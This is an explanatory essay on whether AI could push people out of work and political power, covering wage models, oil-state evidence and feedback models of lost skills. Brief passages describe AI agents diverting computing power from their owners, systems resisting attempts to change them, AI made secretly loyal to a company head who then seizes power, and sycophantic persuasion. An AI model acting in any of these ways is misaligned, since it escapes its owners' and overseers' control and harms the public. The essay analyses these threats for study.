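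A sudden burst of automation could also make wages collapse temporarily. In one simulation, AI quickly takes over a large group of tasks, but a long tail of harder ones remains. Wages crash, then start to recover around the ninth year, once the economy has built enough machines to make workers scarce again.

Society could also reserve some jobs for people, such as judges and priests, even when machines could do them. Korinek and Suh find that enough of these "nostalgic jobs" would keep wages growing. If a government slowed automation to protect wages, the country would lose little output at first but eventually almost all of what it could have produced. Rival countries might not slow their own automation.

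Automating research could raise wages too. If AI speeds up invention, everything becomes more productive, including workers whose pay is no higher than the cost of using the machines that could replace them.

Scarce natural resources have the opposite effect. Korinek and Suh add a fixed supply of minerals that accounts for 10 percent of production and rerun the mildest scenario, in which automation continues at its traditional pace. In the rerun, wages peak after about 10 years and labor stops being scarce after about 25, because the lack of minerals limits how many machines people can usefully build.

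Even if average wages don't fall, many people could be worse off. In a version of the model where workers differ in skill, a shrinking minority who can do the hardest tasks earn more and more, while everyone else's wage equals the cost of having a machine do their work.

### A model that assumes its conclusion

Stiefenhofer (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment*, reaches a bleaker result much more directly. The central equation is

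w = w₀e^(−λa)

where w is the human wage, w₀ the wage before AI, a the share of labour that AI supplies, and λ a number that sets how quickly wages fall. If λ is 5, wages have fallen by 92 percent when AI supplies half the labour. But this is simply an assumption that wages fall exponentially as AI spreads.

Stiefenhofer presents the equation as following from an earlier part of the paper, but in the formulas there, adding AI labour raises the human wage instead of lowering it. The paper then argues that wages reach zero as companies stop employing people. In its own formula, however, the wage rises as companies employ fewer people. For example, if the exponent on labour is one half, cutting the workforce to a quarter of its size doubles the wage.

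The paper calls the transition a "mathematical inevitability", but the mathematics only restates the assumption. Korinek and Suh also make strong assumptions, but they vary them and report when the collapse disappears, so readers can compare each version with the real economy.

### The last few tasks

How quickly this could happen depends on the tasks that AI does worst. Suppose a benefits claim takes ten hours of work and software takes over nine of them. Even if the software is instant, a caseworker can handle at most ten times as many claims, because the tenth hour still needs a person.

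Jones and Tonetti (2026) call such tasks weak links in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* and estimate how much they matter. They find that automation drove most of the growth in American productivity after 1950. If businesses had automated no new tasks after that year, 87 percent of the productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. If AI continues the historical pattern, they expect growth to rise to only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy automate as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until around 2060.

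These figures are preliminary. To measure past automation, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks machines had taken over and when, a step they describe as "heroic". They also assume in their economic model that every task is essential, so growth would speed up sooner in an economy that could manage without some human services.

The weak links also determine who gets the income. In a talk on the same research, Jones and Tonetti (2026) explained that labour's share of income falls to zero if machines eventually do everything. If people keep some tasks permanently, capital's share falls to zero, because machines become abundant and cheap while human work stays scarce. The two futures could look almost identical until only a few tasks are left to automate.

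But slow growth doesn't guarantee safety. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may make its dangers arrive sooner, because someone who uses AI to damage one essential link, such as the financial system, can do a great deal of harm.

### Better pay from a smaller share

Workers' share of income can fall while their pay rises. According to *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026), the US labour share fell from 67.8 percent in 1987 to 58.4 percent in 2019. The paper estimates that more automation would lower the share further but raise average wages, though wages in some industries might fall and inequality might grow. Kulveit and colleagues use a different data series, which puts the share at around 60 percent and which they describe as remarkably stable for over a century. If the share was already falling before modern AI,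 a further fall would be weaker evidence that AI was responsible.

In the model in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), AI's effect on workers depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily companies switch between workers and AI when one becomes cheaper. Adding AI lowers the labour share, the fraction of income that goes to workers, if the elasticity is above 1, but it lowers wages only if the elasticity is above about 3. Between those values, wages rise while the labour share falls.

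*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) predicts the same combination even with AGI. Once computers can do all essential work, a person's pay can't exceed the cost of the computing power needed to replace them. If replacing a nurse takes $60,000 of computing a year, the nurse can earn at most $60,000, however rich the economy becomes. As computing power grows, labour's share of income shrinks towards zero.

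Yet Restrepo also proves that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AGI. If they didn't, some of them could set up a zone without AGI, work as they used to, and earn their old wages.

The proof has two important limits. It assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce inputs. If production also needs land or energy, the people in the zone would have to outbid the AI economy for them. It also compares the future with an economy that has no computing power, whereas today's workers already earn more because they use machines. In Korinek and Suh's example, the wage after the collapse is the same as the wage without machines, so workers have lost nothing by that comparison, but they earn much less than they did at the peak.

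Restrepo adds that how fast this happens depends on what limits AI. If computing power is scarce, companies automate each job gradually and workers have time to move to other work. If good algorithms are scarce, a single advance can make a whole job replaceable, and the people who did it suddenly lose their extra pay.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports Barnett's much more pessimistic estimate of a 33 percent chance that wages fall below subsistence within 20 years and a 67 percent chance within a century. The argument is that companies might add AI workers faster than factories and infrastructure, leaving too few tools for the workers. The argument would fail if people built the factories quickly enough or kept some essential tasks for themselves.

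### Paying for the human touch

In the past, investment in machines raised the value of workers. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell explains that when hammers are plentiful relative to the hands available to use them, hammers lose value and hands gain it. Robots that can use hammers without human help would end this effect.

People might still want some things only from other people, such as live concerts. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) shows that even a weak preference of this kind could matter a lot. It imagines a consumer whose satisfaction is

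10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

where K is what machines provide and L is what people provide. Machines can provide up to ten times as much satisfaction as people. But each extra unit from the machines adds less than the one before, so its price falls. If L stays at 1, workers receive about 9 percent of spending when K is 1, 52 percent when K is 5, and 99 percent when K is 10. People end up spending nearly everything on each other because everything else has become so cheap.

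Forethought doubts that spending will shift to human work. Land, beaches and historical artefacts will also stay scarce, and could absorb the spending instead. Other goods stay valuable because people use them to compete. For example, an army that doubles its robots gains no advantage if its enemy does the same, but it would fall behind if it stopped. Enjoying human work also takes time, so if machine-made entertainment becomes good enough, many people wouldn't attend a merely pleasant concert even if it were free.

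Wages in arts, entertainment and recreation also start from a small share of the economy, less than 0.6 percent of American GDP. Other human services, such as care and teaching, would add to that only to the extent that people still preferred a person to an excellent machine. If most of the spending went to a few star performers, everyone else's wages could still become a negligible part of the economy.

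### Who would own the machines

If wages become less important, people's incomes will depend more on what they own. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) gives US values of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. An economy that paid owners instead of workers would therefore be much more unequal by default.

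Growiec and colleagues expect AI to have little lasting effect on the division of income as long as people have to do some of the essential tasks. If AI can do them all, they expect almost all income to go to the owners of physical capital, including computers and robots. The share going to AI software might rise sharply and then shrink, because companies can copy software freely but have to build hardware. A tax on tokens could therefore raise a lot of money early on and very little later.

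They prefer to tax capital and share the proceeds, or to give everyone a stake in it. The second idea, universal basic capital, would work only if people couldn't sell their stakes, since otherwise many would, and ownership would become concentrated again. A stake grows automatically with the economy, whereas a cash payment grows only if the government keeps raising it. Taxing capital and giving everyone a stake would both work better with international cooperation, because owners can move capital abroad.

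None of these models explains why income would stop going to humans altogether. Growiec and colleagues suggest that managers might let AI systems decide how to use the profits, or that governments might grant AI systems legal rights. There could then be two economies, a booming one that AI runs for its own purposes and a nearly stagnant human one. People in the human economy might become more equal, since the fastest-growing fortunes would no longer belong to any of them. If both economies needed the same land and energy, they might come into conflict.

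*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models AI agents that divert some of their computing power from their owners' purposes to other ends. Automating more of the economy reduces this diversion because useful work brings greater rewards. But automation may also lead companies to give the agents more computing power, which can increase the diversion. In this model, the loss of resources to AI could grow or shrink with the economy, which is more informative than assuming it will grow.

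Growth might also stop depending on workers' savings. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) defines "breakaway" as the point at which the savings from machines and AI can pay for further automation. Before that point, rapid automation can undermine itself by cutting the wages that workers save from.

Suppose an economy earns $100 billion a year and needs to invest $18 billion to keep automating. Owners receive $40 billion and save 40 percent, which is $16 billion, so the economy also needs some of the workers' savings. If the owners' income rises to $50 billion, they save $20 billion and can finance the full investment themselves. In Edhan and Hellman's model, a shift in income toward owners can bring breakaway closer even if total output falls slightly.

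Breakaway doesn't necessarily make workers poorer. More AI lowers labour income if AI is a close substitute for people, and raises it if not. The number of jobs can also shrink while pay in the remaining ones rises, so a large loss of work might not show up in average pay.

### A smaller share of a richer world

Relative disempowerment could happen quickly. Suppose AI systems decide how to use 5 percent of all income and people decide how to use the other 95 percent. If the AI-directed part grows by 20 percent a year and the human-directed part by 2 percent, the two are equal after about 18 years. By then, the income that people direct has risen by about 43 percent. After 30 years it has risen by about 81 percent, but makes up only 13 percent of the total.

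These numbers are invented, and they require very fast growth. When the two parts are equal, the whole economy is growing by 11 percent a year, far above the 2.5 percent that Jones and Tonetti expect for 2075 if AI follows the historical pattern.

If the whole economy grew by only 2.5 percent a year while the AI-directed part still grew by 20 percent, AI and people would direct equal amounts of income after about 15 years, and people would direct about a quarter less than at the start. People would therefore stay comfortable as they lost power only if AI produced enormous growth. Without that growth, a rapid shift of income to AI would make people poorer, and they would probably notice the shift much sooner.

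### What the evidence showed in late 2026

The assumption that AI keeps improving has strong support. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published that November, the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. If that continues, progress could accelerate further.

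The estimate covers one company and tasks with clear instructions, but weak links are often tasks that nobody can specify well. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of it.

The job market has changed much less. HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (December 2026) put American unemployment at 4.0 percent, although hiring had stalled. According to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026), Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies had attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, about 5,000 a month. The bank saw AI holding down employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry.

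The count of layoffs attributed to AI could be too high, because companies may prefer to blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, or too low, because it leaves out jobs lost when companies simply stop hiring, for example, junior designers. Goldman estimated that construction employment tied to data centres was 319,000 jobs above trend. Those jobs show that AI can create work, but many will end when the buildings are finished.

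So far, AI hasn't pushed people out of the American economy as a whole. In Korinek and Suh's model, though, employment and wages would look healthy until shortly before a collapse, so the figures are better evidence that displacement isn't already widespread than that it isn't coming. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) describes the evidence as mixed on whether AI displacement is visible in national data.

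Many forecasters expect this to take decades. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), forecasters estimated when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming it happens this century. The median expert said 2050, and the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record of predicting events, said 2047. The milestone excludes plumbing, nursing and most other physical work, and companies would need time to adopt the systems.

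Those answers date from April and May 2026, before METR's estimate and before AI solved several famous mathematical problems that autumn, so the same people might give earlier dates now. But even a wait of 20 years would help only if people used the time. *Why do we need social singularity?* argues that expecting very capable AI could cause upheaval before the technology arrives, much as depositors who expect a bank to fail can make it fail. Workers who expected to lose their jobs might strike, vote for limits on automation, or give up training, which would make them easier to replace.

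### Measurements that would settle it

Labour's share of income is the obvious first measure of whether growth is pushing people out of the economy, but it can fall for other reasons. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* cites research by Matthew Rognlie showing that much of the measured rise in capital's share came from housing and from companies raising prices further above their costs, not from productive machines. Statisticians would need to separate these effects from income that moved to AI. They should also compare typical household incomes with the prices of housing, food and energy, since workers with a smaller share of income may still be able to buy more.

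Wages alone would give too little warning. A better signal would be the cost of having AI do a worker's whole job, including the parts that are hard to automate, compared with what the worker earns. If AI costs ten times as much, the worker is still expensive to replace. As the cost of AI approaches the worker's pay, that pay has little room to rise, even if it rose last year. Researchers could track this comparison for a few hundred occupations and also record whether people who lose one job find another at similar pay.

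Ownership surveys could show how much of the profit from AI reaches the poorer half of households. Checking Edhan and Hellman's condition would also test whether automation still depends on workers' savings.

The share of spending that AI decides is the hardest thing to measure and probably the most useful. Counting every purchase that involves software would greatly overstate it. At the benefits office, software that reorders paper within a fixed budget hasn't taken control of any income, but software that decides how much to spend on hearing appeals has, unless a manager can understand the decision and realistically change it.

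Auditors could sample large payments by companies and governments and ask who set the budget, who could have refused, and how often anyone did. If AI did most office work for ten years and people still made nearly all of these spending decisions, income wouldn't be moving out of human control, and the main economic danger would be that too few people owned the machines. If AI decided only a small share of the spending, but that share was growing several times faster than the economy, it could pass half in less than two decades.

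## Do people keep control once they are no longer needed?

Even if growth pushed people out of most work, they would still have votes, courts and constitutions. How well these would protect people depends on why they do so now. Gradualists think institutions serve people largely because they can't run without people, so formal rights would lose much of their force once institutions could.

The historical case that people gain political power when rulers need them comes mostly from the sociologist Charles Tilly, who studied how European states formed. For centuries, rulers had to get the money, food and recruits for expensive wars from their subjects. They could take these by force, but people hid their grain, ran away or rebelled, so bargaining was often easier. Towns and landowners paid taxes in return for an assembly with some say over those taxes. When states later needed mass armies,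 they made concessions to ordinary households too. In *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues draw on Tilly to argue that institutions stay accountable in large part because they depend on citizens for revenue, labour, military service and legitimacy.

Rulers' need for their people was not enough to give those people rights. The Russian tsars needed peasants for their fields and armies as badly as any Western king did, yet they kept many of them as serfs. People gained influence where a ruler needed them and they could refuse to cooperate. This history can't show that people lose influence when they are no longer needed, because no European state ever stopped needing its people.

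### States that live on oil

States that depend on oil revenue are the closest thing to a natural experiment. A government with enough oil can pay its officials and police while taxing its citizens very little. Political scientists call such a country a rentier state. Smith and Waldner's *Rethinking the Resource Curse* traces the idea to a 1970 essay on Iran by Hossein Mahdavy. Later scholars summed it up as "no representation without taxation", reversing the American colonists' slogan.

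Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, tested the claim on 113 states between 1971 and 1997, with a model that was roughly

Dₜ = a + b₁Oilₜ₋₅ + b₂Mineralsₜ₋₅ + b₃log(Income)ₜ₋₅ + b₄Islam + b₅OECD + b₆Dₜ₋₅ + year effects

D is a country's democracy score from 0 to 10, and Oil is the value of its fuel exports as a percentage of GDP. The other terms allow for income, religion, membership of the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) and the country's own score five years earlier. Ross estimated b₁ at about −0.035. A country as reliant on oil as Nigeria or Kuwait in 1995, with fuel exports worth about 45 percent of GDP, would score about 1.5 points lower than a similar country without oil.

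Ross also tested three possible explanations for the oil effect. Oil revenue might let a government tax people less, so that they demand less of it, or it might pay for jobs and favours, or for repression. The oil effect shrank by 17 percent when Ross added each country's reliance on personal and corporate taxes to the model, by 7 percent with government spending added, and by 6 percent with military spending added. Taxes seem to matter, as Tilly's account would predict, but they explain only about a sixth of the effect. The link between taxes and democracy also disappeared when Ross allowed two or three years between them.

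Farming provides a better sign that being needed helps people keep control. Exporting food and other crops employs many more people than oil does, brings the state less money, and didn't make countries less democratic.

### The dispute over the numbers

Saudi Arabia and Denmark differ in many ways besides oil, and no list of control variables can cover them all. One solution is a fixed-effects model, which compares each country with itself over time. Ross mentions in a footnote that the oil effect was no longer statistically significant in such a model.

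Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, extended this approach to data going back to 1800. They studied 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals and found that more resource income went with less democracy in 8, with more democracy in 19, and with no clear pattern in 26, and they concluded that there was no resource curse.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and reached a different conclusion. They point out that oil states became somewhat more democratic after the 1970s, but that states without oil became much more so. Looking only at the oil states leaves out the comparison group needed to judge oil's effect.

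They also object that most of those two centuries couldn't reveal an oil effect. No country produced even $100 of oil per person until 1918, and only four did in 1949. Foreign companies then kept most of the profit until the 1970s, when governments seized their assets or renegotiated their contracts. One estimate puts governments' share of the profit at 50 percent in the early 1960s and 98 percent by 1974. The yearly rate at which countries became democracies changed soon afterwards:

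| Period | Without significant oil | With at least $100 of oil per person |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–2002 | 1.23% | 1.58% |
| 1940–1980 | 1.67% | 1.74% |
| 1981–2002 | 3.70% | 1.56% |

If the figures in the last row were a dictatorship's yearly odds of becoming a democracy, its chance of becoming one over those 22 years would have been about 56 percent without oil and 29 percent with it.

To check whether their result depended on using 1980 as the dividing line, Andersen and Ross tried every second year from 1976 to 1990. Oil's overall effect was negative and statistically significant with every dividing line from 1982 onwards, but it was modest. They estimated that oil accounts for about 3 percent of the changes in democracy scores within oil-producing countries after 1984.

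Scholars still disagree about how general the pattern is. Ross's (2015) review of the research finds robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer. Smith and Waldner think the resource curse is almost entirely confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, and that elsewhere oil may even have helped new democracies survive. Mexico and Indonesia became democracies despite producing a lot of oil. But some research finds that governments tend to become more accountable once their oil production starts to decline, as the dependence argument predicts.

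Comparing municipalities within Brazil avoids many of the problems of comparing countries. Since 1997, a fixed formula has shared out royalties from offshore oil among Brazilian municipalities according to their location, their population and the oil price, none of which local politicians can influence. Bhavnani, Fasolin and Lupu (2026), in *Oil Windfalls and a Conditional Political Resource Curse*, compared about 950 municipalities and found that windfalls helped incumbents win re-election, particularly where local institutions were weak. In those places, incumbents hired more public employees and spent more on administration and on their own campaigns. The researchers attribute the difference to politicians expecting strong legislatures, courts and auditors to notice such behavior.

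Together, these studies support a limited version of the dependence argument. Money that doesn't come from citizens seems to help rulers who already face few checks, but the evidence that it undermines governments with strong checks is much weaker.

### How far oil states resemble states run by AI

Unlike Tilly's rulers, an oil state can manage with low taxes, but it still needs people to fight, keep records, arrest protesters and run the oil terminals. Ross found that oil wealth went with higher military spending but not with larger armies. Soldiers can refuse orders or desert, as many of the Shah's did during the Iranian revolution.

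AI might eventually supply a state's officials and soldiers as well as its revenue. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues think the main danger is that people could lose their economic, military, political and ideological leverage at the same time. In the past, people who lost one kind often still had others. When the rich captured a government, the poor could threaten unrest, and a state with a powerful army still needed taxpayers. If they are right, AI could weaken people's control over the state more than oil wealth has in oil states.

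Oil states may give too harsh a picture in another respect. The evidence mostly concerns dictatorships that stayed dictatorships, and Andersen and Ross note that other studies find no average effect of oil on countries that were already democracies. Norway and Canada have plenty of oil and have stayed democratic. But both countries still tax their citizens heavily and need them for nearly every job, so they don't show whether democracy would last if the state no longer depended on its people.

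The Gulf monarchies are evidence against the idea that being needed brings good treatment. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, foreigners do most of the work and have almost no political rights. Citizens, whose work the economy needs much less, get secure public jobs and generous services. Foreign workers have little leverage because employers can replace them and the state can deport them. Citizens do well partly because their rulers want their loyalty. A state run by AI might also look after people it didn't need. But Gulf citizens can't vote their rulers out, so in Bales's terms they are comfortable and disenfranchised.

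Who collects the money also matters. Andersen and Ross argue that oil did little harm to democracy while foreign companies took most of the profit, but became harmful once governments took it. A government that taxed AI companies heavily would be more like an oil state. Fixing the amounts by law might not prevent the harm. Brazil's local politicians had no control over how much oil money they received, but deciding how to spend it still helped them stay in office. A law that paid the money directly to individuals would leave politicians less to give away.

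### Who would hold the power that most people lost?

Power could pass to AI systems, to a small group of people, or to nobody. These outcomes differ in who could change what the AI systems do. If the systems successfully resisted every attempt to change them, as Christiano's influence-seekers eventually might, they would hold the power. If a few executives or officials could redirect the systems, those people would hold it. If every company and ministry could change its own systems but would fall disastrously behind its rivals by doing so, nobody would really be in charge.

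Rose Hadshar argues in an interview with 80,000 Hours that AI could concentrate power in a small group of people. Anyone who wants to run Amazon, invade a country or stage a coup today needs many people to cooperate. Their ability to work is valuable, and nobody can take it from them. Money can also buy only so much human labour, because workers have particular skills and scruples, organisations become inefficient when they grow too large, and children take many years to grow up. These limits largely don't apply to AI workers. Hadshar expects this to strengthen the loop in which wealth buys power and power brings more wealth.

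People could lose control even if elections continue. In one of Hadshar's scenarios, small groups within the parties choose the candidates with the help of AI systems from large technology companies, and those systems favour candidates who suit the companies. Nobody has a job, so voters choose whoever offers the best handouts, and they are happy because they are getting richer. A few oligarchs decide on foreign policy and investment and shape what people hear.

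Someone could also seize power deliberately. The head of an AI company could make its systems secretly loyal to him or her, and each generation of AI could build that loyalty into the next. If the government bought those systems for its ministries and armed forces, the company head could later use them to take over. A head of state could do something similar openly, by insisting that military AI obey the leader personally instead of the constitution. Fewer officials would be left to object, because AI would have replaced many of them.

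Hadshar says AI wouldn't cause extreme concentration if it stopped improving at its current level. The argument holds only if AI eventually takes over most human work and a few organisations stay well ahead of everyone else. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make the second condition less certain. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues note that some now perform nearly as well as the best closed systems, although AI chips still come from very few suppliers.

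Making AI obedient wouldn't prevent any of this, and it would arguably make matters worse. An AI that always tries to do what its operator wants is like an army that follows its commander's wishes even when they are illegal. The danger from disobedient AI might largely pass once engineers learned how to build obedient systems, but the danger from obedient AI would be a state risk, lasting as long as the systems did, because each new operator might abuse them and a good operator might become a bad one.

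One proposal is to build AI that no individual can command. It would serve society across generations, somewhat like a constitutional court, and resist anyone who tried to take it over. But it might also resist legitimate attempts to correct it, so if its designers had given it the wrong values, people could be stuck with them. A less drastic option is AI that follows its operator only within the law, but this works only if courts and legislatures remain independent enough to decide what the law is.

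### Seven ways that AI can weaken public control

Power can also shift through much more routine uses of AI. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues treat government as a loop in which people send in votes, complaints and evidence, institutions turn these into decisions, and people respond to the results. The paper describes seven ways AI could weaken this loop. Some don't depend on any AI misbehaving, so better alignment would do little about them.

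| Threat | What happens | Would better alignment help? |
|---|---|---|
| Belief homogenisation | People who rely on similar models come to describe problems in similar ways | Partly, though current alignment methods help to cause it |
| Belief reinforcement | Assistants that aim to please make people's existing views harder to change | Partly, for the same reason |
| Congested bureaucracy | Cheap, plausible submissions overwhelm officials | No |
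| Epistemic flood | Making claims becomes much cheaper than checking them | Only a little |
| Unauditable authority | Nobody can reconstruct why the AI made a decision | Partly |
| Normative centralisation | Governments that buy AI also import its developer's values | No, since the AI is working as designed |
| Power concentration | People lose several kinds of leverage together | No |

Bureaucracies have become congested even without advanced AI. After the 2020 American election, activists sent local offices so many requests for public records that Maricopa County, in Arizona, had to divert substantial staff time from running elections. With AI, people can write such requests with almost no effort, and each one can be polite, unique and legal. An agency could use AI to sort them, but the sorting system would then determine whose requests officials saw. The agency could also require more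 paperwork or charge for faster treatment, which would favour people with time and money.

Authority that cannot be audited matters most in an office that has already automated its decisions. A court can question an official under oath about why she refused a claim. An AI system can also give reasons, but they may not be the ones that produced its decision, and nobody yet has a reliable way to check. The system may make millions of decisions, far more than judges could review, and its developer may keep its details secret. Alignment research could make the explanations more accurate, but it would not reduce the number of decisions or the developer's secrecy.

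With normative centralisation, a government might not notice that it had lost anything. Developers write documents that set out how their models should behave, including which arguments to treat as reasonable and which requests to refuse. A ministry that uses such a model to draft its advice adopts those judgements unless it has the skill to change them. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues contrast this with cutting a country off from a payments network, where the country at least knows it is under pressure.

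The paper is more useful for identifying what could go wrong than for predicting how much will. It describes seven representative failures but doesn't estimate the size of their combined effect, and its evidence mostly covers individual steps. It also mentions remedies for several of the failures, such as randomly selected citizens' panels, which are much harder to flood than an open inbox.

### Handing over a decision in stages

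A government might keep more control by handing over decisions in stages. For example, a state could let an AI system issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. A doctor would approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then check a weekly sample. The AI could choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin.

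At first the doctor can stop a bad prescription before the patient receives it. Later the doctor can only correct it, and eventually no doctor sees most cases. A scheme that kept a doctor on every case would save much less money, because the savings come from doctors reviewing fewer cases.

The early stages are good at exposing common faults but poor at exposing rare ones. Suppose the AI makes a serious mistake with one patient in 200, and doctors recognise every mistake they see. The chance of seeing no mistakes is 61 percent over the first 100 patients, but only 8 percent over the first 500. If the true rate is one in 1,000, the chance of seeing none in 500 patients is again 61 percent. At the one-in-200 rate, a weekly sample of 20 patients would include a mistake about one week in ten.

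That may be adequate for acne creams. The stakes are low, and the state's doctors would still treat acne themselves, so officials could end the scheme without leaving patients untreated. These conditions would weaken if the same approach spread to most of medicine. If AI eventually wrote most prescriptions, the doctors checking the samples would have less practice at prescribing, and no other staff could take over if the AI failed. To keep control, a state would need a rule that returns a scheme to the previous stage after bad results, as reliably as it advances on patient numbers, and enough doctors to make that return possible.

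### Can AI change what people want?

People could keep the vote and still lose control if AI decided what they voted for. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues cite evidence that AI can be more persuasive than people, and that it does better when it knows whom it is addressing. In a study of 900 participants, Salvi and colleagues (2025) found that giving GPT-4 basic facts about a person's background raised the odds that the person would agree with its arguments by over 80 percent, compared with arguments that weren't personalised. If half of an audience would have agreed with the general version, about 64 percent would agree with the personalised one.

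AI can also influence people who only wanted help with their writing. Jakesch and colleagues (2023) had people write with a language model that favoured a particular opinion, and the participants' stated views moved towards that opinion.

People can defend themselves better against open persuasion than hidden persuasion, because they can see it, refuse to take part, or ask another AI for the opposing case. Those defences would be weaker if a government or a few companies controlled every available chatbot. Even a shift of 1 percentage point, which is a million people in an electorate of 100 million, could matter in a close vote.

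Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues worry less about AI converting large numbers of people to new views than about assistants that agree with their users and models that shape which problems people discuss. Research on older media supports that emphasis. Newspapers and broadcasters have generally been better at setting the agenda and strengthening existing opinions than at changing people's minds. Experiments on individual users can't show whether AI would narrow public debate over ten years.

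### Evidence that would settle the question

If institutions serve people mainly because they need them, a government that needs people less should become less responsive to them even where courts, auditors and newspapers are strong. If these checks are the main reason, responsiveness should fall mainly where they are weak. The Brazilian study supports the second explanation, but it doesn't test what happens when governments need fewer workers, because oil royalties replaced none of the municipalities' staff and in some places paid for more.

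A government planning to automate casework in several hundred benefits offices could run a better test by copying the Brazilian design and choosing by lottery which offices went first. Researchers would then compare how often claimants won appeals, how quickly managers acted on complaints, and whether a newly elected government could get an office to change its decisions. They would need to track these outcomes for at least five years, because a reassuring result after one year would be weak evidence. Andersen and Ross found that oil's effect on democracy was almost five times as large over five years as over one.

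Researchers couldn't responsibly run such an experiment on an army, but they could estimate how many people would have to cooperate for a government to stay in power after losing an election. These people include soldiers, police, election officials and the engineers who keep the systems running. If their number fell from hundreds of thousands to a few hundred, people's control would have weakened even if every election so far had gone smoothly.

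If well-governed offices became clearly less responsive after automating only part of their work, the gradualists' case would be much stronger. If ten years of heavy automation produced no such decline, it would be reasonable to think that laws and habits can protect people who are no longer needed, at least for a while. Neither result would show what happens in a state that needs almost nobody, because no such state exists.

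## Do the feedback loops run away, and can societies recover?

A government that finds its automated offices becoming less responsive might fix them within a year, or it might find that no one still knows how. The outcome depends on whether balancing feedback, which corrects the decline, is stronger than reinforcing feedback, which worsens it.

### Two models of a weakening office

Two small illustrative models, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, show how much runaway decline and recovery depend on the shape of the feedback loop. Let x be a benefits office's capacity to do its job without its software, from 0 (none) to 1 (full). Let d be the pressure that automation puts on this capacity, for example by taking away the cases staff would have practised on. The rate at which capacity changes over time is dx/dt.

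In the outside-repair model, the office can always hire trained people from elsewhere:

dx/dt = (1 − x) − dx

The term in brackets restores lost capacity, and the term dx reduces it. The two cancel when x is 1/(1 + d), so capacity settles there. More pressure always lowers this level but never causes a sudden drop. When the pressure ends, capacity returns to 1, however low it fell.

In the inside-repair model, only the office's own caseworkers can train new ones:

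dx/dt = x[(1 − x)(x − 0.2) − d]

Below 0.2, the office has too few experienced people to pass on the work, so it loses capacity even with no pressure. Above that, it can rebuild if the pressure is low enough.

| Pressure (d) | Capacity with outside repair | Capacity with inside repair |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.07 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| 0.12 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| 0.15 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| 0.17 | 0.85 | 0 |

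At low pressure, an auditor could easily mistake one kind of office for the other. Once d exceeds 0.16, the inside-repair office collapses, and if it has fallen below 0.2, it does not recover even when d returns to zero.

The collapse takes time, though. If pressure jumps to 0.20 when capacity is 0.8, capacity takes about 19 units of time to fall to 0.2, and the office recovers fully if the pressure ends before then. The longer managers wait, the more they have to reduce the pressure. The office recovers if they cut it below 0.15 when capacity has fallen to 0.5, but they have to cut it below 0.07 if capacity has fallen to 0.3.

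The trap also depends on the office getting no help. If other offices lend it trainers, which adds 0.02(1 − x) to the inside-repair equation, even an office that had lost everything would recover after the pressure ended, reaching 0.8 in about 28 units of time. A collapse is therefore permanent only if the lost skills must be taught by skilled people and there are none elsewhere. One office could usually borrow trainers, but a country that had automated all its offices at once might not find any.

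### The enrichment paradox

Several researchers published models of this kind in 2026. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, made the most serious attempt to connect one to data. Their equation for human capability, H, is

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

D is the share of work that people delegate to AI, α is the speed of learning and β the speed of forgetting. The small number ε lets people relearn a skill from nothing. A second equation controls delegation:

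dD/dt = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δD(1 − D)D̄

People delegate more when the AI's ability, K, exceeds their own, and when average delegation, D̄, is higher. The constants γ and δ set the strength of these two influences.

In simulations of 100 people, average capability stayed above 0.80 when K was below 0.80. It fell to 0.59 at a K of 0.85, 0.16 at 0.90, and 0.05 at 0.95. The fall was steepest around 0.85, which Park and colleagues call the critical threshold. This threshold ranged from about 0.82 to 0.92 when they varied the other settings.

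Nobody has observed this threshold outside the simulation. The paper's measure compares AI with human experts on tests of general knowledge, coding, medicine and law, and GPT-4 had already reached 0.86 on it in March 2023. The model's steps have no fixed length in years, so the absence of an obvious collapse since then doesn't refute the threshold. Park and colleagues describe it as a hypothesis that follows from the model.

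The model's forgetting rate was fitted separately to four earlier studies, of students, doctors, people using GPS and airline pilots. Each study supplied only one figure for lost skill, which a single adjustable rate can always match, so these fits don't test the model.

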